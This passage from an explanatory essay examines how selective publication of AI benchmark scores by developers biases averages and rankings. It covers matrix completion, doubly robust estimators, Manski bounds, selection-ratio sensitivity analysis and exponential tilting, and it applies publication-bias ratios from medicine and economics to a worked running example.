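Smola (2026), in *Submodular Benchmark Selection*, got much worse results on an earlier version of the BenchPress data, with 83 models and 49 benchmarks. Smola used a simple linear predictor and measured its accuracy by R², which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for predictions no better than each benchmark's average. With five benchmarks as inputs, R² ranged from −0.30 to 0.12, depending on how Smola chose the five. On a complete table of 5,452 models and 57 subjects, R² was between 0.88 and 0.92.

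These figures are compatible with those of Zeng and Papailiopoulos. R² depends on squared errors, so a few large errors can lower it sharply without affecting the median error, and Smola's predictor had fewer scores to work with. But a predictor's estimate of its own accuracy can be far too high. For one set of five benchmarks, the fitted correlations implied an R² of 0.76, while the actual value was −0.09. According to Smola, too few models had scores on the same benchmarks to estimate the correlations well.

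### The response curve behind the Epoch Capabilities Index

The Epoch Capabilities Index can also predict unpublished scores, because its formula, σ(a(C − D)), gives a score for any model capability C, benchmark difficulty D and benchmark slope a. Ho and colleagues chose an S-shaped curve because they expect scores to stay near zero while a benchmark is too hard, then rise roughly in line with capability until it becomes too easy. After the same conversion that BenchPress uses, the formula becomes aC − aD. The first term multiplies a number for the model, C, by a number for the benchmark, a, and the second is a constant for each benchmark, so the index closely resembles matrix completion with one factor.

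The scores alone do not determine the scale. Adding the same amount to every capability and difficulty leaves all the predictions unchanged, as does doubling them all and halving the slopes. Ho and colleagues therefore set the difficulty of one older benchmark, WinoGrande, to 0 and its slope to 1. They also dropped models with scores on three or fewer benchmarks, so a developer that publishes very little about a model can keep it out of the fit.

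Suppose a benchmark has a slope of 2 and a difficulty of 2, and a model's other scores imply a capability of 2.5. The predicted score is σ(1), or 73%. If the developer withheld the result because it was only 55%, the prediction is 18 points too high. The error can grow if other developers also withhold low scores. Suppose models with a capability of 2 average 50% on the benchmark, but their published scores average 58%. If the slope stays at 2, the fitted difficulty falls to about 1.84 and the prediction for the first model rises to 79%.

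The curve fits published scores fairly well, with an average R² of 0.71 for benchmarks with more than 25 scores and 0.81 for those with more than 40. Some of the errors are shared by models from the same company. Several Claude models did better than predicted on SWE-bench Verified, a programming test, and worse than predicted on GeoBench, which involves images, while Gemini models did better than predicted on GeoBench. If a company didn't publish scores for the type of test on which its models are relatively weak, a statistical model that gives each AI model a single capability number would overestimate the missing scores.

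### Hidden scores and withheld scores

All these accuracy figures come from published scores, which researchers can hide, predict and then check. They cannot check a prediction of a score that a developer withheld.

In the running example, suppose the prediction model's only input is whether an AI model is strong or weak. It then predicts the mean published score in each group, which is 75 for strong models and 62.5 for weak ones.

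| Results | Number | Actual mean | Mean prediction | Median error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Published | 120 | 70 | 70 | 5 |
| Withheld | 80 | 45 | 66.9 | 22.5 |

Hiding published scores and predicting them would give a median error of 5 points, with no tendency to predict too high or too low. But the predictions for the unpublished scores are almost 22 points too high on average. Filling the gaps with them raises the overall mean from the correct 60 to 68.75, which is also the result of weighting by strength alone.

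Testing predictions against published scores cannot establish that the predictions of unpublished scores are accurate, because published scores alone cannot show whether developers withhold scores for being low. A model's other scores can help correct for this as shadow variables, but only if exclusion holds. Exclusion means that, among models with the same score on a benchmark, their other scores do not predict whether that score was published.

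Better predictions can reduce the bias because they leave less variation for developers to select on, but even with an error as small as BenchPress's, the bias can still be noticeable. Suppose that scores are normally distributed around the value implied by a model's other scores, with a standard deviation of 9 points, and that developers publish better-than-expected results with probability 0.9 and worse-than-expected ones with probability 0.3. Testing the predictions on held-out published scores would then give a median error of 4.6 points, like BenchPress's. The withheld scores would be 9 points lower than predicted on average, and the completed mean would be 3.6 points too high.

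The plain average of the published scores would also be 3.6 points too high, so completion would remove none of the bias. This is because developers here select only on the part of the score that the predictions miss. If they also favoured strong models, completion would correct for that part of the selection.

In real completions, the scores used to make the predictions may also be a favourable selection. Zeng and Papailiopoulos give two figures for the share of their scores that came from the model's own developer. One implies about half, and the other is about four in five. They also found larger errors for low-scoring models and for benchmarks with few scores. Blank cells are common on such benchmarks, so the typical error there is probably above 4.6 points even without self-censoring.

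The researchers acknowledge that popular models and benchmarks are over-represented, contrary to the usual assumptions of matrix completion. They say BenchPress predicts what the public record would imply rather than what a controlled re-test would find. Smola calls the assumption that scores are missing at random "unlikely", because a model's age, developer and popularity affect which benchmarks people run on it. An analyst could record and adjust for those factors, but could not handle self-censoring the same way.

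### Experiments that hide scores selectively

Researchers can learn more by starting with an almost complete table and hiding scores according to a known rule. Lin and Lin (2026) did this in *Balance of Benchmarks* to stress-test their method for ranking models. The method fits a response curve to each benchmark and gives less weight to benchmarks with similar descriptions, so that near-duplicates don't dominate the ranking. These weights are not estimates of publication probabilities.

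The main dataset, WildScores, contains 5,371 developer-reported scores for 354 model configurations on 148 benchmarks, which fill 10.3% of the cells in the table of configurations and benchmarks. The comparison dataset, from the independent testing company Artificial Analysis, covers 605 configurations and only 14 benchmarks, with 64.2% of the cells filled. An independent tester can choose a short list of benchmarks and run them on nearly every model, so the gap in coverage does not measure how many scores developers withhold.

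For the stress test, Lin and Lin used scores from 30 model configurations on BIG-bench, a large collection of language tasks. For each task used for fitting, they kept a quarter, half or three-quarters of the scores. In the strongest version, a score one standard deviation above the task's average had about 55 times the sampling weight of a score equally far below it. They also reversed the rule to favour low scores. They then ranked the models using the remaining scores and measured how well the ranking agreed with results on 25 other tasks.

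| Scores kept | Chosen at random | High scores favoured | Low scores favoured |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 0.174 | 0.112 | 0.074 |
| 50% | 0.212 | 0.133 | 0.134 |
| 75% | 0.206 | 0.148 | 0.188 |

The figures are average rank correlations, where 1 is perfect agreement. Selective hiding reduced agreement in every case. With a quarter of the scores, models moved an average of 3.7 places from their position in the full ranking when the hiding was random, 5.0 when it favoured high scores and 6.6 when it favoured low ones. Agreement fell by similar amounts when every benchmark had equal weight. The correlations were low even with random hiding. Each figure averages only three random draws, so small differences between them mean little.

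This experiment measures errors in rankings, which can be quite different from errors in the mean. If selection raised every model's average by 10 points, the ranking would still be correct, but the mean would be 10 points too high. Lin and Lin also chose the selection rules, so the results cannot show which rule developers follow.

In another experiment, they copied the pattern of filled and blank cells from WildScores onto the BIG-bench table, and the average correlation fell from 0.230 to 0.084. The copied pattern was unrelated to the BIG-bench scores, so the experiment shows the effect of sparse and uneven reporting without self-censoring. They write that the actual reporting process in WildScores "remains unidentified" and that unreported scores may follow a different distribution.

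The WildScores data could support a more direct check for selective reporting, because Artificial Analysis has measured 13 of the benchmarks itself, including for models whose developers reported no score. An analyst could compare those models' independent scores with those of models whose developers did report. If the models without reported scores did worse, after allowing for each model's general strength, that would be evidence of selective reporting, although some developers may never have run the test.

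Qu, Heng and colleagues (2026), in *An Interpretable and Scalable Framework for Evaluating Large Language Models*, simulated an extreme form of self-censoring at the level of single questions. They generated right and wrong answers from a formula with an ability for each model and an easiness and a slope for each question, then hid every wrong answer to a randomly chosen set of questions. They report that their fitting method still ranked the models well and recovered the underlying scores accurately.

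This design makes recovery easier than it would be with published benchmark scores. Qu and colleagues generated the data from the same type of formula that they fitted, so the formula they fitted had the correct shape. They also left the data on the other questions complete for every model, which allowed a fair comparison of the models' abilities. Developers who decide separately for each model which scores to publish don't leave a set of benchmarks with scores for every model.

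Recovering the ranking also does not guarantee a correct average. Suppose that models answer half of all questions correctly and that an analyst sees no wrong answers on a fifth of the questions. The visible answers are 55.6% correct. On the censored questions every visible answer is right, so the formula fits best when it predicts that every model would get them right. A fit that ran to completion would give an overall accuracy of

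0.8 × 50% + 0.2 × 100% = 60%,

which is further from the true 50% than the uncorrected figure. The ranking could still be accurate because of the other questions. A fitting procedure that stopped early, or penalised extreme values, would give a less extreme average, but then the stopping rule or the penalty would be determining the answer.

### Combining predictions with weights

Statisticians often combine a prediction model with weights in a doubly robust estimator. If m is the predicted score and π the publication probability, the estimator is the average over all results, published and withheld, of

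m + R(Y − m)/π.

Augmented inverse probability weighting predicts a score for every result, published or not, and averages the predictions. It then corrects that average using the prediction errors on published results, each weighted by one over its publication probability. When scores are missing at random, the estimate is right in large samples if either the predictions or the probabilities are right, which is why statisticians call the method doubly robust.

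Self-censoring removes this protection if both parts depend only on covariates. In the running example, the predicted scores for strong and weak models (75 and 62.5) equal their published means, and the estimated publication probabilities (0.72 and 0.48) equal their publication rates. The errors on published results cancel out within each group, so the correction is zero and the estimate stays at 68.75, which is 8.75 points too high. Checking the two parts against the data would not reveal the error, because both match it.

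With the publication probabilities given the score, 0.9 and 0.3, the correction is

[63 × 5/0.9 − 9 × 35/0.3 + 27 × 17.5/0.9 − 21 × 22.5/0.3] / 200 = −8.75,

and the estimate is 60. Now the predictions hardly matter. If the analyst predicted 50 for every result, the correction would be +10 and the estimate would again be 60.

Predictions can make up for bad weights only if they are also accurate for the withheld results. Strong models' withheld scores average 50, while their published scores average 75. To calculate the withheld average from the published scores, the analyst must multiply the number of published results at each score by the odds that developers withhold a result with that score. These odds are 0.1/0.9 for a high score and 0.7/0.3 for a low one, so the 63 high and 9 low published scores imply 7 high and 21 low withheld ones, which average 50. The prediction model therefore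 needs the same information about self-censoring as the weights do.

Doubly robust estimators for self-censored data, such as those Miao and Tchetgen Tchetgen study, give more limited protection. They allow for a mistake in how either the scores or the baseline publication probability varies with the covariates, but they still need the correct odds ratio for withholding, which is 1/21 in the example. If an analyst assumed 1/5 and fitted everything else to the data, weighting and prediction would both give a mean of 63.4. Their agreement would not be evidence that this mean was right, because both methods would use the same wrong odds ratio.

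Combining the two methods is more useful when an independent body re-tests a random sample of withheld results, because that body then knows the selection probabilities. The re-tests measure the predictions' average error, so even a large bias can be corrected. Accurate predictions can also reduce the number of re-tests needed. If the prediction errors had a standard deviation of 6 points, compared with 13.3 for the withheld scores, a standard error of 1 point would require 6 re-tests instead of 21. However, so few re-tests would give only a rough idea of how much the errors vary.

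## The range of answers when the weights are unknown

If an analyst has no credible shadow variable, no register and no way to re-test withheld results, many different averages will fit the published scores. The scores still rule out some averages, so the analyst can report the range that remains.

### Worst-case bounds

The simplest way to find the range is to replace every missing score with the lowest possible score, and then with the highest. The economist Charles Manski set out this method in 1989. *Microeconometrics with Partial Identification* (Molinari, 2020) describes Manski's original example, a survey of homeless people. Researchers interview a random sample and return six months later to see who has found a home, but can locate only some of them. The share with a home is lowest if none of the missing people have one and highest if all of them do.

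If developers published a share p of their results, and scores can run from y_min to y_max, the target mean lies between

p × (published mean) + (1 − p) × y_min

and

p × (published mean) + (1 − p) × y_max.

In the running example, p is 0.6 and the published mean is 70, so on a scale from 0 to 100 the target mean is between 42 and 82. The width of the range is the share of results withheld times the length of the scale, here 0.4 × 100 = 40 points. When the target is a proportion, the width is the share withheld, as *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined* (2026) points out.

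Ranges like this are often too wide to be useful. According to *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023), the statistician William Cochran used worst-case bounds for surveys with missing data in 1953 but abandoned them because the results were so conservative. In the public AI data that Ho and colleagues collected, fewer than a fifth of the pairs of models and benchmarks have scores, so the bounds on the mean over all pairs would be about 80 points apart. The method is more promising for the tests that developers ran, provided that they published most of the results.

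Manski began with the data alone, then added assumptions one at a time and reported how each changed the range. Each row of the table keeps the assumptions of the rows above it.

| Added knowledge or assumption | Lowest mean | Highest mean |
|---|---|---|
| Developers ran 200 tests, scored from 0 to 100 | 42 | 82 |
| Every score is either 40 or 80 | 58 | 74 |
| High scores are at least as likely to be published as low ones | 58 | 70 |
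| High scores are at most 3 times as likely to be published | 60 | 70 |

Readers can stop at the last row whose assumption they accept. The second row's assumption is the least realistic, because real tests have many possible scores. If the 70 withheld low scores averaged 30 instead of 40, the true mean would be 56.5, which is below the supposed minimum of 58. The third row's assumption is safer when developers prefer to publish high scores. Under this assumption the bias cannot be negative, so the published mean is an upper limit on the true mean, whatever the scoring scale.

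Some scores, such as Chatbot Arena's ratings, have no maximum, so the worst-case range for their average would be infinitely wide. Molinari gives bounds for the median that are finite if more than half of the results are public. With 60% published, the median of all results must lie between the 17th and 83rd percentiles of the published ones. These bounds would not help with Meta's Llama 4 ratings, nearly all of which are private.

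### Assuming a selection ratio

*Sensitivity analysis for publication bias in meta-analyses* (Mathur and VanderWeele, 2020) narrows the range by assuming a value for the selection ratio, k. It calls a study favourable if its effect is statistically significant and in the expected direction. If favourable studies are k times as likely to be published as the others, each published unfavourable study should count k times as much as it otherwise would.

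Without the extra weight that meta-analysts give to precise studies, the corrected mean is

(n_H × ȳ_H + k × n_L × ȳ_L) / (n_H + k × n_L),

where n_H and n_L are the numbers of high and low scores published, and ȳ_H and ȳ_L are their averages. This is the Hájek estimator with an assumed ratio in place of a known one. In the example it is (7,200 + 1,200k) / (90 + 30k).

| Assumed ratio | Corrected mean | Fewest tests developers could have run |
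|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70 | 120 |
| 3 | 60 | 180 |
| 5 | 55 | 240 |
| 9 | 50 | 360 |
| Increasing without limit | Approaches 40 | No limit |

The last column assumes that developers published every high score, so there were 90 high scores, and the 30 published low scores represent 30k low scores in total. If developers also withheld some high scores, they must have run more tests for the same ratio.

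An analyst who knows that developers ran 200 tests can therefore rule out any ratio above (200 − 90) / 30, or about 3.67, and any mean below 58. Without the count, the mean could be anywhere from just above 40 to 70, even if the analyst is sure that developers favour high scores. Knowing the count narrows this range from 30 points to 12, although it gives no information about any withheld score.

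The analyst needs only an upper limit on the number of tests, not an exact count. If the analyst knew only that developers had run at most 250 tests, the minimum would be 54.4. A count that is too low is more dangerous, because the range can then exclude the true mean. If developers reported only 150 tests, the minimum would be 64, which is above the true mean of 60.

When nobody knows the count, an analyst can try several values for p, the share of results published. Hu and colleagues credit the statistician John Copas with doing this for meta-analysis in 2013, showing how the estimated effect changes with the proportion of studies published. In the example, the minimum is 40 + 30p, which is 64 if developers published 80% of their results and 52 if they published 40%.

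### The ratio that would change a conclusion

Mathur and VanderWeele's main proposal is to turn the calculation around. Instead of choosing a ratio, the analyst chooses a mean q that would change the conclusion and works out the ratio needed to reach it:

k = n_H × (ȳ_H − q) / (n_L × (q − ȳ_L)).

The mean in the example would fall to 50 only if the ratio were 90 × 30 / (30 × 10) = 9. That would require at least 360 tests, so someone who knew that developers had run only 200 could reject a mean of 50 without knowing anything else about their decisions. The "fail-safe number", an older measure introduced by the psychologist Robert Rosenthal in 1979, counts the unpublished results needed to overturn a finding. Here that number is 240 if every withheld score is 40, which again makes 360 tests in all.

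Mathur and VanderWeele applied their method to 75 studies of violent video games and aggressive behaviour. The average correlation was between 0.15 and 0.18, depending on the statistical model, and no ratio could reduce it to zero. Reducing it to 0.10 would take a ratio of 11 in the simplest model and 28 in the others. Ratios of only 3 to 5 would reduce the lower end of the confidence interval to 0.10. In a meta-analysis of a class of cancer drugs, it would take a ratio of at least 8 to eliminate the estimated benefit, but in two of the three models a ratio of about 2 would be enough for the confidence interval to include no benefit.

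As the ratio grows, the favourable studies receive less weight, and the corrected estimate approaches the average of the unfavourable studies alone. Mathur (2024), in *Assessing robustness to worst case publication bias using a simple subset meta-analysis*, recommends reporting this average as a worst case. In a sample of meta-analyses from several sciences, this average had the same direction as the uncorrected estimate in 66% of cases, and in 25% its confidence interval also excluded zero.

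The worst case is often informative in medicine because a study can count as unfavourable for being too small to give a significant result, even if it found a sizeable benefit. With benchmark scores, an analyst would normally define unfavourable results as low scores, so their average, and hence the worst case, is bound to be low. It still gives a lower limit. In the example, the average must be above 35 whatever the ratio, as long as the published low scores are typical of the withheld ones.

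That condition is the method's main weakness. It assumes that selection depends only on whether a result is favourable, so developers would be as willing to publish a very unfavourable score as a slightly unfavourable one. The method also needs enough unfavourable results. A meta-analysis of optimism and diet had only two, and the worst-case interval for the correlation ran from −0.95 to 0.92, nearly the whole range of possible values. If a release announcement contains only favourable scores, the method has no unfavourable ones to give extra weight.

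### Exponential tilting

A single ratio requires a cut-off between high and low scores, and it treats all the scores on one side of the cut-off alike. Exponential tilting replaces the step with a smooth curve. Each extra point of score multiplies the publication probability by the same factor:

π(y) = c × exp(δy).

The analyst assumes a value for δ, the strength of the tilt. The constant c cancels, and the corrected mean is

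Σ y × exp(−δy) / Σ exp(−δy),

where both sums run over the published results. For two scores that are d points apart, the selection ratio is exp(δd). A ratio of 3 between scores of 80 and 40 therefore means that δ is ln(3)/40, or about 0.0275, and the corrected mean is again 60.

The advantage appears when scores take many values. If the published scores follow a bell curve with standard deviation s, tilting lowers their mean by δs². With a published mean of 70 and a standard deviation of 17.3, as in the example, the same tilt would give a mean of 61.8.

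The exponential curve would eventually rise above 1, and probabilities cannot exceed 1, so statisticians often apply the exponential to the odds of publication instead. Each additional point then multiplies the odds by exp(γ). The logistic formula of Huang and colleagues has this form for test statistics. In 1999, Daniel Scharfstein, Andrea Rotnitzky and James Robins developed a similar sensitivity analysis, in which the analyst tries a range of slopes, for clinical trials where patients drop out.

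Tilting the odds gives the mean of the withheld results:

withheld mean = Σ y × exp(−γy) / Σ exp(−γy),

with the sums again over the published results. In the example, the odds of publication are 21 times as high for a high score as for a low one, so the withheld mean is

(90 × 80/21 + 30 × 40) / (90/21 + 30) = 45,

which again makes the overall mean 60. This version requires the count of tests, but it also respects the count automatically. However large γ is, the withheld mean cannot fall below 40, so the overall mean cannot fall below 58.

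An analyst has to be clear about whether a number is a selection ratio or an odds ratio, because the same publication rule here has a selection ratio of 3 and an odds ratio of 21.

### Ratios measured in other fields

An analyst can judge which ratios are plausible by looking at fields where researchers have measured them. The most direct evidence comes from antidepressant trials, because companies must report the results to the FDA whether or not they publish them. Turner, Cipriani and colleagues (2022), in *Selective publication of antidepressant trials and its influence on apparent efficacy*, counted a trial as transparently published if the journal article agreed with the FDA's conclusion. For older drugs, nearly all the positive trials met this criterion but only 4 of the 37 others did, a ratio of about 9. For drugs approved from 2008 to 2013, all 15 positive trials and 7 of 15 negative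 ones met it, a ratio of about 2.1.

These ratios depend on what counts as publication. *The cumulative effect of reporting and citation biases on the apparent efficacy* covers 105 trials, including many of the same ones. Companies published 98% of the positive trials and 48% of the negative or questionable ones, so the ratio was about 2. But 10 of the 25 published negative trials were reported as positive, for example because the article left out unfavourable outcomes. If only accurately reported trials count as published, the ratio is 3.4. The lower ratio is the right one for weighting an average of published scores, but weighting would not correct the misreported results.

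Ratios estimated from meta-analyses tend to be lower. *Publication bias in meta-analyses from the Cochrane Database of Systematic Reviews* (2015) examined 1,106 medical meta-analyses and found that significant results in favour of a treatment were 27% more likely to be included than other results. For safety, results that showed no evidence of harm were 78% more likely to be included than those that showed harm. Mathur and VanderWeele estimated ratios for 58 large meta-analyses in several sciences and found an average of 1.17, with a confidence interval that included 1. They estimated that 95% of the true ratios were below 3.51. In a collection on developmental psychology, however, the average was 4.70, and the estimated value below which 95% of the true ratios fell was 9.94.

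Some studies report odds ratios, which look larger than the corresponding selection ratios. *Extent of publication bias in different categories of research cohorts* combines four groups of studies that researchers had followed from the start, and finds an odds ratio of 2.40 for significant results. If half of the non-significant studies were published, then 71% of the significant ones were, a selection ratio of only 1.4.

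In *Identification of and correction for publication bias*, Andrews and Kasy (2017) estimated much higher ratios, about 3 for studies finding that minimum wages reduce employment and more than 30 for laboratory experiments in economics and psychology. The table applies these ratios to the 120 published scores of the running example.

| Source of the ratio | Selection ratio | Corrected mean |
|---|---|---|
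| Average of 58 meta-analyses (Mathur and VanderWeele) | 1.17 | 68.8 |
| Medical efficacy (Cochrane meta-analyses) | 1.27 | 68.1 |
| Medical safety (Cochrane meta-analyses) | 1.78 | 65.1 |
| Newer antidepressants (Turner and colleagues) | 2.1 | 63.3 |
| Minimum wages (Andrews and Kasy) | About 3 | About 60 |
| 95th percentile of 58 meta-analyses (Mathur and VanderWeele) | 3.51 | 58.4 |
| Older antidepressants (Turner and colleagues) | About 9 | About 50 |
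| Laboratory experiments (Andrews and Kasy) | Over 30 | Below 44 |

Without a count of the tests, an analyst would have little reason to exclude any of these means, but a count of 200 rules out the last two.

Applying any of these ratios to AI developers is a matter of judgement. Nobody has measured the ratio for AI scores, and most of the medical and economic figures compare significant results with non-significant ones, a distinction with no clear counterpart in a table of percentages. The ratio might be higher than in medicine because developers control both the tests and the announcements and don't need a journal's approval. But it might be lower because customers expect scores on well-known benchmarks, and outside testers may publish a score that the developer leaves out.

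The ratio probably also depends on the type of document. Mathur and VanderWeele found preliminary evidence that selection was mild in their meta-analyses because these included results that the original papers had mentioned only in passing. The ratio of more than 30 in economics came from a project that replicated the most important significant finding in each paper, so it reflects the choice of a headline result as well as the decision to publish. By analogy, an average of scores from release announcements may need a larger ratio than an average of scores from system cards.

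Even within one field, the ratio can change quickly. For antidepressants, it fell from 9 to about 2 after new rules required trials to be registered and their results reported. Turner and colleagues think the rules played a major part, but acknowledge that lawsuits and public criticism might have brought a substantial improvement anyway. AI developers have faced public criticism too, but there is no comparable register of AI evaluations.

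The ratio could also be below 1, for instance if developers publish low scores on dangerous skills to reassure people. A ratio of one-third would raise the mean in the example to 76, although a count of 200 tests rules out any mean above 74.

### Estimating the ratio from the published results

Andrews and Kasy try to estimate the ratio instead of assuming it. One of their two methods uses replications, in which researchers repeat published studies with new samples. Without selective publication, an original study should be as likely to find a larger effect than its replication as a smaller one. If large effects are more likely to be published, the originals will tend to be larger. For any two results a and b,

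(frequency of original b, replication a) / (frequency of original a, replication b) = π(b) / π(a).

Suppose that re-tests in the running example give the opposite score one time in ten. If an independent body re-tested all 200 results, 10 would change from high to low and 10 from low to high. Among the published results, 9 would change from high to low and 3 from low to high. Dividing 9 by 3 gives the correct selection ratio without any information about the withheld results. But the estimate would be very uncertain because it is based on only 12 changed results. A 95% interval would run from below 1 to about 17.

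The method depends on random differences between the original score and the re-test score, and on many benchmarks these are small. Epoch's re-runs of GPQA Diamond were all within three points of the reported scores. Comparisons like these could indicate whether developers are more willing to publish an 87 than an 84, but they provide little direct evidence about whether developers are more willing to publish an 80 than a 40. The re-test must also use the same settings as the original. If a developer uses a prompt that adds 3 points to every score and the re-test doesn't, the original scores will tend to be higher even if the developer publishes everything, and the gap would look like selective publication.

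The other method compares small studies with large ones, using only the published estimates and their standard errors. If the true effects are similar in both, the estimates from small studies should differ from those of large studies only in having more random error. When insignificant results go unpublished, the published small studies have unusually large estimates, because a small study needs a large estimate to be significant. This pattern shows how the chance of publication changes with the result, but only in relative terms, which is enough for the Hájek estimator.

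For 18 economics experiments, the replication method implied a ratio of about 34, and the method that uses only published results implied about 26. Both figures are very uncertain because there are so few studies, but their similarity gives some support to the second method's assumptions.

Those assumptions are much less plausible for benchmark scores:

- **True effects are unrelated to standard errors.** On a test with 200 independent questions, the standard error is about 3.5 points for a model that gets 50% right and 2.1 for one that gets 90% right. It therefore depends on the very quantity that the analyst wants to estimate. Longer and shorter benchmarks also differ in subject and difficulty, so comparing them does not solve the problem.
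- **Publication depends on the estimate divided by its standard error.** In economics, this determines whether an effect is significantly different from zero. Nobody decides whether to publish a coding score by checking that it is significantly above zero, since almost every score is.
- **Estimates are approximately normal, with known standard errors.** This is reasonable for scores in the middle of a long test, but not for scores close to 0% or 100%. The usual standard error also leaves out the effect of the prompt and other settings.

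The method might work better for a model's lead over its best rival, because zero is a natural threshold and developers may care whether the lead is clear. But the size of the lead could still be related to its standard error, and rivals choose which of their own scores to publish.

### Rankings of developers

Readers often care more about which developer is ahead than about an average. Suppose developer A publishes 45 scores of 80 and 15 of 40, and developer B publishes 40 scores of 80 and 20 of 40. Their published means are 70 and 66.7. If the selection ratio is 3 for both, the corrected means are 60 and 56, and A is still ahead. If the ratio is 3 for A and 1 for B, the corrected means are 60 and 66.7, and B is ahead. The ranking reverses whenever A's ratio is more than 1.5 times B's, which is a small difference compared with how much the ratio varies between fields.

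When scores take many values, the ranking can reverse even if both developers follow the same rule. Suppose A's published scores have a mean of 70 and a standard deviation of 20, while B's have a mean of 67 and a standard deviation of 10. If both sets follow a bell curve, the earlier tilt of 0.0275 per point lowers A's mean to 59.0 and B's to 64.3. A's scores vary more, so selection raised their average more.

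The number of tests run can sometimes show which developer is ahead. In the two-score case, B's true mean is at most 66.7 if B does not favour low scores when publishing. If A withheld seven results or fewer, its true mean must be higher than that, even if all the withheld results were 40s. If A withheld eight or more, the published scores and the count cannot establish which developer is ahead.
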